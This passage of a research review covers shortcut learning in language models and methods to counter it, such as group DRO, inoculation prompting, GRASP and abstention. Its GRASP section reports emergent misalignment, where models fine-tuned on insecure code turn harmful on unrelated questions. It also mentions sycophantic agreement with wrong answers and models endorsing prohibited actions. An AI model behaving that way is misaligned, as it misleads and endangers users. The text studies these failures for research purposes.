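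### Shortcuts that nobody has identified

If a shortcut is easier to learn than the task, a weak model should learn the shortcut and little else. Developers can then use the weak model as the bias model without knowing what the shortcut is. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) compared two such weak models from earlier work, a very small version of BERT and a full-sized BERT trained on a small part of the data.

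On the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS, ordinary BERT got 39% right. With a bias model built from overlap features, the two methods tested scored 65% and 67%. With the tiny BERT as the bias model, four variants scored between 64% and 75%, so leaving out the information about overlap did not hurt accuracy. The full-sized BERT trained on a small part of the data was less useful as a bias model. The debiased models scored 53% and 57%, and some of the other combinations never trained properly.

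A weak learner doesn't separate shortcuts from parts of the task that are simply easy. For example, if it learns that "superb" means a good review, the main model will learn less from reviews that contain "superb".

### Training for the worst group

Another approach is to divide the training data into groups and judge the model by the group where it does worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on MNLI, looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the highest average loss in any group:

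$$\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$ and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. In the 1,000-example dataset, a model that follows the shortcut with 95% confidence has a loss of 0.05 on each ordinary example and 3.0 on each counterexample. Ordinary training minimizes the average of these losses, which is about 0.2. Group DRO minimizes only the highest group loss, 3.0, so it trains the model on the counterexamples until another group has a higher loss.

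Group DRO barely helped at first. When Sagawa and colleagues used it to train BERT until the model fitted nearly all the training data, accuracy in the worst MNLI group was 66.4%, compared with 65.7% for ordinary training. A model that has memorised the rare examples has almost no loss left in any group, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct. When they stopped training early, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7% with group DRO, compared with 66.0% without it. Average accuracy was 81.4% with group DRO and 82.8% without.

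Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. For negation in MNLI, a search for four words provides these labels. Labeling many thousands of online comments by the religion or ethnic group they mention takes much more work.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this labelling by using a first model's mistakes to find the counterexamples:

1. Train an ordinary model for a short time.
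2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model from the start, with each of those examples repeated several times.

If the first model has learned only the shortcut, it gets exactly the 50 counterexamples wrong in the 1,000-example dataset. If each counterexample is then repeated so that it appears 19 times, the dataset has 950 examples where the shortcut fails and 950 where it works.

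Liu and colleagues tested this on MNLI, a set of toxic comments and two image datasets. Accuracy in the worst group was an average of 16.2 points higher than with ordinary training, which closed 75% of the gap to group DRO. Average accuracy was 4.2 points lower.

Training of the first model has to stop before it memorises the counterexamples, or there will be no mistakes to collect. Liu and colleagues used a small validation set with group labels to choose the stopping point and the number of repeats, and found these labels essential, so the developer still has to know which groups matter. Mislabelled examples are another risk, because the first model will get many of them wrong and the second model will then train on each of those many times.

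### The shortcut is still readable

A model that stops relying on a shortcut may still represent it. Mendelson and Belinkov trained simple classifiers to detect word overlap and negation from the internal representations of debiased models. They scored each feature by compression, which is the number of bits needed to send its values without the representations divided by the number needed with them. A higher score means the feature is easier to extract from the representations.

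For word overlap in models trained on MNLI, compression was 1.9 before fine-tuning, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning and between 3.6 and 4.9 after debiasing. When the researchers increased $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss to debias more strongly, compression rose further. They had expected models that did better on tests like HANS to have representations that contain less of the shortcut, not more.

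Two of the seven debiased models on SNLI were exceptions to this pattern, with lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model. Across seven combinations of dataset and feature, models with larger gains on out-of-distribution tests tended to have higher compression, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. For negation on MNLI, however, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation comes from only six to eight models, so the weaker ones provide little evidence.

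Mendelson and Belinkov accept that readable features aren't necessarily a fault. Joshi and colleagues' explanation that the model still needs features like "not" makes this more convincing. But the result matters if a developer wants to remove a feature such as gender from the representation, because debiasing the model's predictions doesn't remove it and could make it easier to recover.

### Asking for the shortcut during training

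The methods so far were designed for classifiers that choose from a few labels. Developers now often fine-tune models that write free text and follow instructions, which makes possible a simpler method called *inoculation prompting*. They train the model on prompts that include an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on restaurant reviews with Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model had to rate each review's sentiment from 0 to 4, and the prompt included tags such as "food" or "ambiance" for the topics in the review. The researchers selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. In the test data, reviews mentioning ambiance had the lower ratings.

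In one study, researchers added a sentence to the training prompts saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others. When they left this sentence out of the test prompts, the model was much more accurate than one trained in the ordinary way. The best of six wordings recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious correlation. These results are averages over at least ten training runs. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much worse, so it wasn't enough for the training and test prompts to differ. Adding a sentence only to the test prompt, saying that ratings don't depend on category, made little difference.

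The instruction does a similar job to the bias model in a product of experts. It accounts for the shortcut during training, so there is less error left for the weights to correct, and the developer then removes it. Wichers and colleagues offer a rough formula for this:

$$T_{after} - T_{before} = k\,(T_{data} - T_{instructed})$$

$T$ measures how strongly a trait shows in the answers. The left side is the change that training causes when the instruction is absent. $T_{data}$ is the level in the training answers, and $T_{instructed}$ is the level the original model shows when given the instruction. The constant $k$ measures how well training with the instruction carries over to prompts without it.

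Suppose the training answers show the trait 100% of the time, and the original model shows it 10% of the time without the instruction and 90% with it. If $k = 1$, training with the instruction raises the trait from 10% to 20%, while training without it would raise the trait to 100%. According to the formula, instructions should work best if they already bring out the trait in the original model. For the restaurant reviews, the correlation between how strongly an instruction brought out the trait and how well it worked was 0.90. In three other settings, it was between 0.57 and 0.69.

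The formula also predicts a failure that the researchers then found. They trained a model on answers that were both empathetic and playful while instructing it to be playful. The model didn't become playful, but it didn't learn much empathy either, because playful answers tend to be empathetic. The same could happen with a shortcut that overlaps with the task. For example, an instruction to treat every "not" as a contradiction might also keep the model from learning about the real contradictions that "not" creates.

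Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In an experiment on models that agree with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Inoculation also had a side effect in the restaurant-review experiment, where the inoculated model relied on the ambiance shortcut more than the ordinary model did when the test prompt asked for it.

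Developers have to be able to describe the shortcut in words before training, but they don't need to label any examples. In Wichers and colleagues' tests, the instruction didn't significantly harm task performance when the data didn't contain the unwanted behaviour, so developers can add it even when they only suspect a shortcut.

### Removing one direction from the update

Fine-tuning can also teach a model something that nobody thought to look for. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. This doesn't happen when the data present the same insecure code as educational. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that the model learns both the task and a malicious persona that comes with the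 examples. They treat this as a kind of shortcut learning.

Their method, GRASP, works with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a small correction $\Delta W$ to each of many weight matrices. Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction $v$, an output direction $u$ and a strength. The strongest pattern is the top singular direction. GRASP treats it as the unwanted trait:

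1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each matrix, find the vectors $u$ and $v$ of the strongest pattern in $\Delta W$, and keep them fixed from then on.
3. Discard $\Delta W$ and fine-tune again from the start. At every step, remove that pattern from the gradient $g$ before updating the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

The term $\langle g, uv^\top\rangle$ measures how much of the pattern is in the gradient. For instance, if $u$ and $v$ are both $(1, 0)$, the pattern is the top left entry of a 2 × 2 matrix. Removing the pattern changes a gradient with rows (5, 1) and (2, 3) into one with rows (0, 1) and (2, 3).

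The method rests on three assumptions:

- **The trait is coherent.** It pushes the weights in the same direction on every example, and only the strength of the push varies.
- **The task is complex.** Its average push is spread fairly evenly over many directions, $r_T$ of them.
- **The trait is surprising.** The original model doesn't expect it to go with the task, so its average push $\bar\alpha_S$ is much larger than the task's, $\|\mu_T\|$.

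Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern GRASP finds is close to the trait's true directions $u_S$ and $v_S$:

$$|u^\top u_S|\,|v^\top v_S| \ge 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha_S\sqrt{r_T}} - \text{noise}$$

A value of 1 is a perfect match. If the task's push is a fifth as strong as the trait's and covers 25 directions, the bound is 1 − 2 × 0.2/5 = 0.92, minus the noise. More data reduces the noise but not the 0.08 gap. They also prove that removing the pattern removes at most a fraction of the task's push proportional to $1/\sqrt{r_T}$.

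GRASP was tested on three datasets: insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model, and bad medical advice and financial advice from Reddit with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The Reddit posts were chosen so that 70% leaned right, and the evaluation measured how far the model's answers on topics such as immigration moved to the right.

| Training data | Unwanted trait, ordinary | Unwanted trait, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
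|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% misaligned | 0.0% | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% misaligned | 0.5% | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Financial advice | 0.137 drift to the right | 0.061 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The misalignment figures leave out incoherent answers. With those included, the ordinary model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 59.1% of the time, and GRASP still reduced this to zero. GRASP kept 98% of the task performance, which here means the ability to write insecure code.

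The original model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, so fine-tuning on the Reddit posts made the advice worse, and GRASP recovered only part of the loss.

Other recent methods edit the model's internal activations instead of its gradients. Concept ablation fine-tuning removes a labelled direction from the activations during training. On insecure code, its two versions left 0.5% and 2.4% of answers misaligned, with task scores of 84.8 and 87.3. Removing a direction only when the model is in use can do more damage. Doing this with the direction GRASP had found for the medical data reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but it also lowered the task score from 2.28 to 1.18 and made the model refuse 65 of 800 general questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that the original model may use such a direction for legitimate purposes. GRASP leaves the direction in place and only stops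 fine-tuning from building on it. Joshi and colleagues similarly lost task accuracy when they erased overlap from a model's representations.

Like a weak bias model, GRASP doesn't require developers to know anything about the shortcut in advance. But they have to either trust its assumptions or inspect the direction and judge whether it is unwanted, because the strongest pattern in a simple task could be the task itself. The researchers picked datasets that plausibly fit the assumptions and didn't test the classic NLI shortcuts. One of these, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction, looks like a poor fit for the assumptions because most hypotheses don't contain the word and the counterexamples push the weights the other way.

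### Averaging over edited inputs

Someone who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, correct the predictions instead. For each input, another model or a simple rule writes one version for every value of the shortcut and leaves everything else the same. The original model classifies all the versions, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

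$$f(x) = \sum_s w_s(x)\, M(x_s)$$

Here $x_s$ is the version with shortcut value $s$, $M$ is the model's predicted probability of the label, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1.

One of their tasks is to decide from a biography whether someone is an attorney or a paralegal, with gender as the shortcut. Suppose that 90% of paralegals and 10% of attorneys in the training data were women, and that the job details in one biography make it 80% likely that the person is a paralegal. A model that has learned the training data perfectly will assign a 97.3% probability to "paralegal" if the biography is about a woman and 30.8% if the same biography is about a man.

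Matton and colleagues prove that the best prediction that ignores the shortcut is an average of this kind, with each value weighted by its frequency among training examples with the same task-relevant content. For these job details, the share of women is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The weighted average is 0.74 × 97.3% + 0.26 × 30.8% = 80%, which is exactly what the job details support. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training probabilities, that the edits are perfect, and that gender and job details are independent once you know the occupation.

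However, the user doesn't know the 0.74. Suppose instead that in the training data 99% of the paralegals and 55% of the attorneys were women, and that the job details make a paralegal 95.2% likely. The model would again predict 97.3% and 30.8%, but the right answer would be 95.2% instead of 80%. Unlabelled test data can't in general show which case is true, since gender and occupation may be related differently there. The weights therefore can't usually be recovered from the trained model.

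Matton and colleagues suggest two ways around this. The first is to weight each version by the probability the model assigns to its text. These weights are correct if the model's text probabilities match its training data and the edits don't make one version less natural than another. The second is to weight all versions equally, which gives 64% in both cases above. The resulting probabilities are wrong, but under the same assumptions as before, they still rank the examples correctly from most to least likely.

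They fine-tuned six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on data where the shortcut was strongly linked to the label, then tested them on data where the link was reversed. They trained some models to predict the whole text and others to predict only the answer. The second task was to judge whether a maths solution is correct, with the user's stated opinion as the shortcut. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5.

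| Task and training | No correction | Equal weights | Text-probability weights | Trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, whole text | 0.271 | 0.913 | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| Occupation, answer only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.814 | 0.945 |
| Maths, whole text | 0.062 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.688 |
| Maths, answer only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.654 | 0.791 |

The text-probability weights did better when the model had trained on the whole text, as you would expect, because otherwise its text probabilities wouldn't reflect the fine-tuning data. Matton and colleagues also give a procedure that chooses between the two kinds of weights without labels, and it usually chose the better one.

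The method also helped models that had not been fine-tuned. On the maths task, these models scored 0.113, which means they mostly repeated the user's opinion, and equal weights raised the score to 0.609. For occupation, the score rose only from 0.762 to 0.792.

To use the method, you have to know the shortcut and all its possible values, and run the model on each version of the input. You also have to be able to change the shortcut without changing the correct answer. This is possible for a user's opinion or a person's gender, but removing "not" from a hypothesis often changes the label, so averaging over the two versions would mix the answers to two different questions.

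## Adding richer context

Balancing tries to stop a model from associating "amazing" with positive reviews. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let the model learn this association and then teach it the contexts that reverse the word's praise, such as negation ("not amazing") and sarcasm ("amazing, it broke on the first day").

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that someone who has only seen "amazing" in cheerful sentences can still understand "not amazing", because they know what "not" does to other words. A model with this ability could treat "amazing" as positive by default and override that when the context requires it. Schwartz and Stanovsky therefore want training data to cover negation, sarcasm, humour, metaphor and presupposition, which is what a sentence takes for granted ("Jo stopped smoking" presupposes that Jo used to smoke). To choose what to cover, dataset builders could use linguists'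 inventories of constructions, which also describe how constructions combine and affect the truth of a statement. Developers could also add texts containing these phenomena to the pretraining data, or pretrain an existing model further on them. Schwartz and Stanovsky don't claim that the idea is new, and they didn't test it.

In practice, adding richer context overlaps with balancing. Suppose that 1,000 reviews contain "amazing", of which 900 are positive and 100 are negative because of negation or sarcasm. A dataset builder could balance them by deleting 800 positive reviews. If the builder instead adds 200 negative reviews with new kinds of negation and sarcasm, the positive share falls from 90% to 75%. This also weakens the correlation between the word and the label. But because the aim is to cover these constructions, the builder can stop while most reviews containing "amazing" are still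 positive.

"Context" here can mean either a wider range of constructions in the training data or information in a single input that determines the answer, such as the year in a question about who is president.

### More constructions in the training data

McCoy and colleagues tried the first kind by adding pairs from the HANS templates to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger, and retraining BERT. Its HANS score rose close to 100%, and its MNLI accuracy hardly changed. To find out whether BERT had learned more than the templates, they repeated the training with some templates left out and tested it on those.

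The results were mixed. BERT did well on unseen templates that begin with an adverb, where "certainly" preserves an entailment and "probably" doesn't. But it failed on entailed passives, which were deliberately hard because the added data had similar sentences with the opposite label. BERT also improved on another team's sentences about comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

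A much smaller addition can also help. In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT lacks the grammar it needs for HANS or has learned it but doesn't use it for NLI. If BERT already has the grammar, training on a few examples of one construction should improve its results on others too.

Their best method swapped the subject and object of a hypothesis from MNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "non-entailment". They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs. Even the largest was less than half a percent the size of MNLI's training data.

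With the largest set of new pairs, BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments in HANS rose from 28% to 73%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%. These are averages over 15 training runs with the new pairs and 100 without them, so chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain the gain. Some of the gain comes from predicting entailment less often, since accuracy fell on the HANS pairs where overlap gives the right answer.

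The benefit extended to constructions that weren't in the added data. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on sentences with prepositional phrases, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", and from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses. BERT therefore seems to have learned much of the grammar already. Passives were again an exception, with 13% accuracy even with the largest set. Adding passive examples didn't fix this (accuracy was 1%), and a mixture of passives and swaps worked less well overall than swaps alone, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the number of constructions they cover.

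### Constructions in pretraining

Pretraining text already contains plenty of negation, which by one estimate occurs in about a quarter of English sentences. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) suspect that models lack practice with cases where adding or removing a "not" makes a passage incoherent. They made such cases by taking pairs of consecutive Wikipedia sentences and using a set of rules to change the second. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" was originally followed by "It didn't display any images", which the rules changed to "It displayed some images".

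They further pretrained BERT and RoBERTa to tell real continuations from altered ones, using up to a million pairs. They then fine-tuned and tested the models on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation, and on MNLI pairs to which other researchers had added negation. CondaQA has several edited versions of each passage, so it also measures how often a model answers a question correctly for every version. The table gives the percentages before and after the extra pretraining.

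| Model | CondaQA accuracy | Correct on every version | Negated MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.4 → 47.8 | 3.4 → 3.6 | 63.5 → 65.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.5 → 51.9 | 3.6 → 11.1 | 67.5 → 67.7 |
| RoBERTa | 48.2 → 57.3 | 2.4 → 17.6 | 67.1 → 66.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.9 → 68.0 | 29.6 → 34.0 | 69.9 → 69.9 |

The gains on CondaQA barely carried over to MNLI. They may not be specific to negation, because RoBERTa improved even more on passages where an editor had removed the negation (from 44.1% to 59.6%).

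This experiment covers only one construction and uses small, old models. Nobody appears to have tested the full proposal by adding many kinds of construction throughout a large model's pretraining text and measuring whether the model then relies less on shortcuts.

Models may not need special data for every construction. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) tested BERT on inferences that are rare in MNLI. After ordinary fine-tuning, BERT consistently took "some" to imply "not all", and it also learned some presuppositions.

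### Stating the situation

The second kind of context leaves the default alone and tells the model when it doesn't apply. If $x$ is a sentence, $y$ its label and $c$ a situation in which someone might write it, the best prediction from the sentence alone is an average over the possible situations:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_c p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$$

Suppose people who write "the party went well" are sincere 90% of the time and sarcastic 10% of the time. Without more information, a model should give "positive" a probability of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the next sentence is "The fire brigade has just left," sarcasm becomes much more likely and the probability should fall. The model can learn this and still default to 0.9 when it has no such context.

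In defeasible inference, new information can weaken or overturn a conclusion. If something is a bird, you can infer that it flies, until you learn that it is a penguin. Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues (2020) turned this into a task in *Thinking Like a Skeptic*. The model gets a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and a third sentence called an update, and decides whether the update makes the hypothesis more or less likely. In an example from *NLI under the Microscope* (2025), the premise is that some people are sitting around a rectangular table, and the hypothesis is that they are having a work meeting. The update that they are toddlers makes the hypothesis less likely.

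Rudinger and colleagues built their dataset from SNLI and two collections about everyday events and social norms. Crowd workers wrote both strengthening and weakening updates for the same hypotheses, so a model can't do well by reading only the hypothesis. But a model can still find cues in the updates. On the SNLI part, Srikanth and Rudinger found that RoBERTa got 65% right from the update alone and 82% with the full input.

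They also repeated their editing test on this task, changing the hypotheses but not the updates. For instance, "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the claim that a dimly lit concert is at night but strengthens the claim that it is during the day. RoBERTa got about 75% of the edited examples right, so it was using the context, but this doesn't show that training on defeasible inference reduces shortcuts on other tasks. Testing that would require training otherwise identical models with and without such data and comparing them on something like HANS, which nobody appears to have done.

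A model can also generate some of the context. *Think about it! Improving defeasible reasoning by first modeling the question scenario* (2021) had a model generate a graph of what influences what in a situation and use it as extra input, which improved the model's answers to defeasible inference questions. For sarcasm, *The Register Gap* (2026) cites a method that retrieves background information for the prompt and raises F1 by up to 9.87%.

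Sometimes the missing context is a convention for interpreting the words in the prompt. Suppose two rules each apply only if the other does not. Whether you can conclude anything about either rule depends on how you interpret "not". *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested models on problems like this with and without the intended interpretation in the prompt. Without it, two frontier models used the same default interpretation, which would be wrong for a rulebook that follows a different convention.

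### How recent models handle negation and sarcasm

Negation still causes errors. Yoon and colleagues asked models a question and, if they got it right, asked it again with a negation. A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain should not answer "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?". Across questions about facts, logic and images, Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%, though neither was its developer's strongest model. Models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident in it. However, people rarely ask such questions, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

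Misreading a "not" can matter more in other settings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt used a simple negation.

Even some cheap models now identify certain kinds of sarcasm almost perfectly. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tested 59 models on made-up posts about academic research. One post praises a finding for holding up in every analysis, "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 models labelled it sarcastic. But on 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misclassified, GPT-5 Mini got 99% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them right. Llama 3.2 3B, small enough to run on a home computer, got 4%.

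These posts are easier than much real sarcasm. Two language models wrote them, typically by combining lavish praise with weak evidence, and Haman kept only those that three strong models labelled the same way. In early 2025, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Reddit posts, which were much harder. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 38.5%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Each question required three correct judgements, so this score corresponds to about 73% accuracy per judgement if the errors were independent. Stronger models have come out since.

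Tone of voice and facial expressions make the task even harder. In *SarcasmReasoner* (2026), the best open model without special training had an F1 score of 63% on a set of television clips. Training on sarcasm raised a smaller model's score from 55% to 72%. This supports teaching the construction directly, but a test on similar clips can't rule out that the model learned new artifacts.

### Too many constructions and new shortcuts

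No list could include every way of changing what a word conveys. In Nigerian public discussion, for example, switching from Standard English to Pidgin can signal sarcasm, and *The Register Gap* points out that benchmarks built only from English text miss this. Constructions also combine, and ten that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations, so dataset builders have to hope that models generalise from a small sample. Models sometimes do. For example, Rezaei and Blanco's rules covered only "not", "n't" and "never", but the models still improved on CondaQA, which has more than 200 expressions of negation.

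A bigger danger is that data made to teach a construction will contain artifacts of its own. BERT's failure on entailed passives is one example, and Yoon and colleagues found another when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on negated questions. The share of answers the model changed after a negation rose from 58% to 97% on questions similar to the training data and from 47% to 87% on other benchmarks. But the model was mostly giving stock answers. On the similar questions, the most common answer in each category (such as cities) rose from about 9% of replies to 92%. When the model's most common answer was the one the negation ruled out, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before fine-tuning.

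Yoon and colleagues got better results by training the model to move away from its original answer, without specifying a replacement. The more confident the model had been, the further it was trained to move. After this training, it changed 85% of its answers on the other benchmarks and gave much more varied replies. When the answer to avoid was the one the model was biased towards, it switched 40% of the time, so the bias was weaker but still there.

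Longer inputs also give a model more features to exploit, as the cues in the defeasible updates show. A model could learn to revise its conclusion whenever a new sentence appears. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for defeasible reasoning, guards against this by revealing facts one at a time and including some that are irrelevant. To do well, a model has to identify which new facts should change its conclusion.

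## Letting models abstain or ask

Most language tasks make the model pick a label even when the input lacks the information needed to determine the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky suspect that this encourages shortcuts, because a model that has to choose has "nothing to lose" by guessing from a weak cue. They propose letting models abstain (decline to answer) or ask the user for more information, and they hypothesize that models with these options would depend less on spurious correlations.

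Their example is the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". The writer could be delighted or disappointed. They gave the sentence to a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled only positive or negative, which classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods of estimating each word's influence all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three words. They acknowledge that one sentence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

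The argument that a model loses nothing by guessing applies better to tests than to training. A test gives no credit for a blank answer, but in training, cross-entropy loss already rewards a classifier for hedging. Suppose half the people who write an ambiguous sentence in a review are pleased and the rest are disappointed. A model that gives "positive" a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. At 99.99%, the average loss is about 4.6, because the loss is 9.2 whenever the writer was disappointed. Training would therefore correct overconfidence on such sentences if the data contained enough of them. More likely, the data contain few, and the model applies what it learned from clearer reviews.

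A "can't tell" label could help by bringing sentences with unclear sentiment into the training data. Like adding negated or sarcastic reviews, this would weaken the link between words such as "great" and the positive label. Letting a model abstain only after training leaves its weights unchanged. The model can then withhold some answers based on the shortcut, but it relies on the shortcut as much as before.

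### When a model should answer

The standard rule for abstaining is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the problem in the 1950s for machines that recognise printed characters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $c$. If the model's top label has probability $p$, answering has an expected cost of $1-p$. The model should therefore answer only if $1-p \le c$, or

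$$p \ge 1 - c$$

With an abstention penalty of $c = 0.2$, the model answers only if its probability is at least 80%. Its probability for the film review is 99.99%, so it would abstain only if the penalty were below 0.0001. If half of the people who write such reviews are really disappointed, the true expected penalty for answering is 0.5, and the model should have abstained. Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities, but here the model's confidence comes from the shortcut.

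Researchers judge a model that can abstain by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. In the earlier dataset, where the shortcut works on 950 of 1,000 examples, a model that follows the shortcut with 95% confidence would answer every example at $c = 0.2$, with 100% coverage and 5% risk. On test data where the shortcut works only half the time, its coverage would still be 100%, but its risk would be 50%.

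### Confidence that comes from a shortcut

That model is perfectly calibrated on its own training data, meaning that its confidence matches its accuracy. A model can therefore be well calibrated on in-distribution data and still rely entirely on a shortcut.

Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *The Reliability Paradox*, tested whether well-calibrated models rely on shortcuts, using five models of BERT's generation and eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as a shortcut if the three words that influenced it most were also among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label. Models with better calibration tended to use more shortcuts. On a news-topic dataset, confidence and accuracy differed by only about 0.01 on average, while 92–97% of predictions counted as shortcuts. The pattern had exceptions, such as question-type classification, where BERT used the most shortcuts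 and had by far the worst calibration. The measure also counts reliance on words like "awesome" in a positive review as a shortcut, though a model arguably should use them.

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) controlled the strength of the shortcut directly. They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on data about some of these people and then asked the models about others.

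They tried to detect false answers from the model's output probabilities and with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on its internal activations. Some detectors worked well at $\rho = 0$, but most failed at $\rho = 0.9$. This makes sense because when a surname determines the birth city 90% of the time, that city is a good guess and deserves a high probability. The probability therefore can't be used to tell whether the model recalled a fact about this person or guessed from the name.

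The researchers found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As a stand-in for $\rho$, they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. When the overlap was greater, models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten runs. On the two open models where they could run every detector, most did barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. Overlap is a rough measure, since two names can also appear together because the answer is correct.

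Abstention can widen the gap between examples where a shortcut works and examples where it fails. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and grouped the examples by label and by whether they contained a negation. When the model abstained on the half of the test examples where it was least confident, its accuracy on the rest rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. On photographs where gender is a shortcut for hair colour, an image classifier's accuracy in the worst group fell as it abstained more.

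Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy on the examples it still answers. Suppose the model gets 40 of 100 examples in a group right, and half of the 20 predictions it is least sure of are right. Dropping those 20 leaves 30 right out of 80, so accuracy falls from 40% to 37.5%. In a group where the model gets 80 right, the same step raises accuracy to 87.5%. Jones and colleagues prove a general version of this for symmetric distributions of confidence that meet a further condition on their shape. Under these conditions, abstaining raises accuracy in a group if the model was right on more than half of it to begin with, and lowers it otherwise.

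They also tried abstention on models trained with group DRO, which minimizes the highest loss of any group. As these models abstained more, their accuracy on the worst group rose consistently. Abstention was therefore more useful once another method had reduced the shortcut's effect.

### Learning when confidence is misplaced

A second model can learn to predict when a question-answering model is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) fine-tuned BERT on SQuAD and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and a dataset it hadn't seen. BERT was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so having it abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold still let through too many mistakes.

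They therefore trained a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether BERT's answer is correct. Its only inputs are the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that was not in the test. The table gives the percentage of questions each method could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%, averaged over 20 pairings of datasets.

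| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a third dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect knowledge of BERT's mistakes | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The calibrator closes less than a third of the gap at 80% accuracy, and less than a fifth at 90%. It improves because it is trained on examples of BERT failing outside SQuAD. Developers therefore need some out-of-distribution data, but it doesn't have to come from the dataset the model will eventually be used on.

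### Questions without answers

Kamath and colleagues wanted BERT to abstain when it would be wrong. Another reason to abstain is that the question can't be answered from the text provided. The original SQuAD had no such questions, so a model could pick the phrase that looked most relevant without checking that it answered the question.

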